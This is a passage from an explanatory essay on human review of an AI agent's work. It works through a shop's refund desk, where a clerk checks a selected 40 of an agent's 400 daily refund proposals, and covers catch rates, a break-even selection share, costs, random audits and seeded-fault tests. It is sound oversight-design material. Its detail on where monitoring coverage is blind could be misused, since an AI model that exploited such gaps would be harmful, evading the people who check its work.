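Removing the person goes wrong when they were doing something that nobody had recorded, like the nurses at Duke who made the alerts acceptable to doctors. A firm should trace what the person adds before removing them, and seed faults afterwards to see what now gets through. It should also decide who will take over if the software fails, because the people who once did the work will lose practice. In some cases the firm can't remove the person, because a law may require someone competent to take part or the people affected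 may have a right to reach a human being.

### Forty refunds at nine minutes each

Suppose that eight of the refund desk's 400 daily proposals are bad and that the clerk catches 15% of the bad ones, which is about the rate expected from the seeded faults if one bad refund in ten is over $500. If the shop has made rejections final, the clerk stops 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bad refunds a day, and the other 6.8 go out.

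The shop now sends the clerk only 40 cases. In the same six hours, the clerk can spend nine minutes on each instead of 54 seconds. If the 40 include six of the eight bad refunds, and the clerk catches 60% of those, the clerk stops 6 × 0.60 = 3.6 a day. The clerk misses 2.4, and two more go out without review, so 4.4 bad refunds get through each day, down from 6.8.

The improvement depends on the selection. Let *s* be the share of bad refunds that reach the clerk. The new desk stops more than the old one if

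8 × *s* × 0.60 > 8 × 0.15

which gives *s* > 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The selection must include more than a quarter of the bad refunds, or more than two of the eight. The eights cancel, so the break-even point is the same however many bad refunds there are. Choosing 40 cases at random would include only a tenth of them, and the clerk would stop about one every two days, which is worse than before. If the extra time raised the clerk's catch rate only to 30%, the selection would have to include more than half.

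The shop could base the selection on records that the first agent doesn't control. The agent's own confidence would be a poor basis, because it doesn't account for anything the agent has overlooked. Software could pick out refunds for goods that never came back, claims from customers with many recent refunds, and cases where a second program interprets the customer's message differently from the first agent. Under the new rule, repeat refunds can go straight to the manager. That would remove some of the bad cases that are easiest to catch from the clerk's share, so the shop should then measure the clerk's catch rate again.

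Each of the 40 cases opens with the customer's message, the payment history and the returns record. The clerk enters an amount before seeing the agent's proposal, which also gives the clerk daily practice in handling refunds without the agent. About one case in seven is bad, up from one in 50, so the clerk has more reason to expect that a careful check will find a problem.

The change may also make financial sense. If the clerk earns $20 an hour, six hours of review cost $120. The old desk therefore spent $100 for each bad refund it stopped, which is too much when many of those refunds are for $40. The new desk spends about $33 for each.

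The other 360 refunds go out without a person's approval. The shop tells its customers and auditors this, and the manager who chose the arrangement is responsible for the result. To find out what the selection misses, the shop could use five of the clerk's 40 reviews for refunds picked at random from the rest. With two bad refunds among the 360, these random checks would include one only about once every 36 days. They may reveal a kind of fraud nobody had thought of, but they are far too slow to measure *s*.

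A faster method is to use seeded faults. The shop can put 40 known bad refunds through the selection software and count how many it sends to the clerk. If it sends 30, the true share is probably between about 62% and 88%, well above the break-even point. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the selection rules. The clerk couldn't notice if the share dropped below a quarter, because the missing refunds would never appear on the screen.
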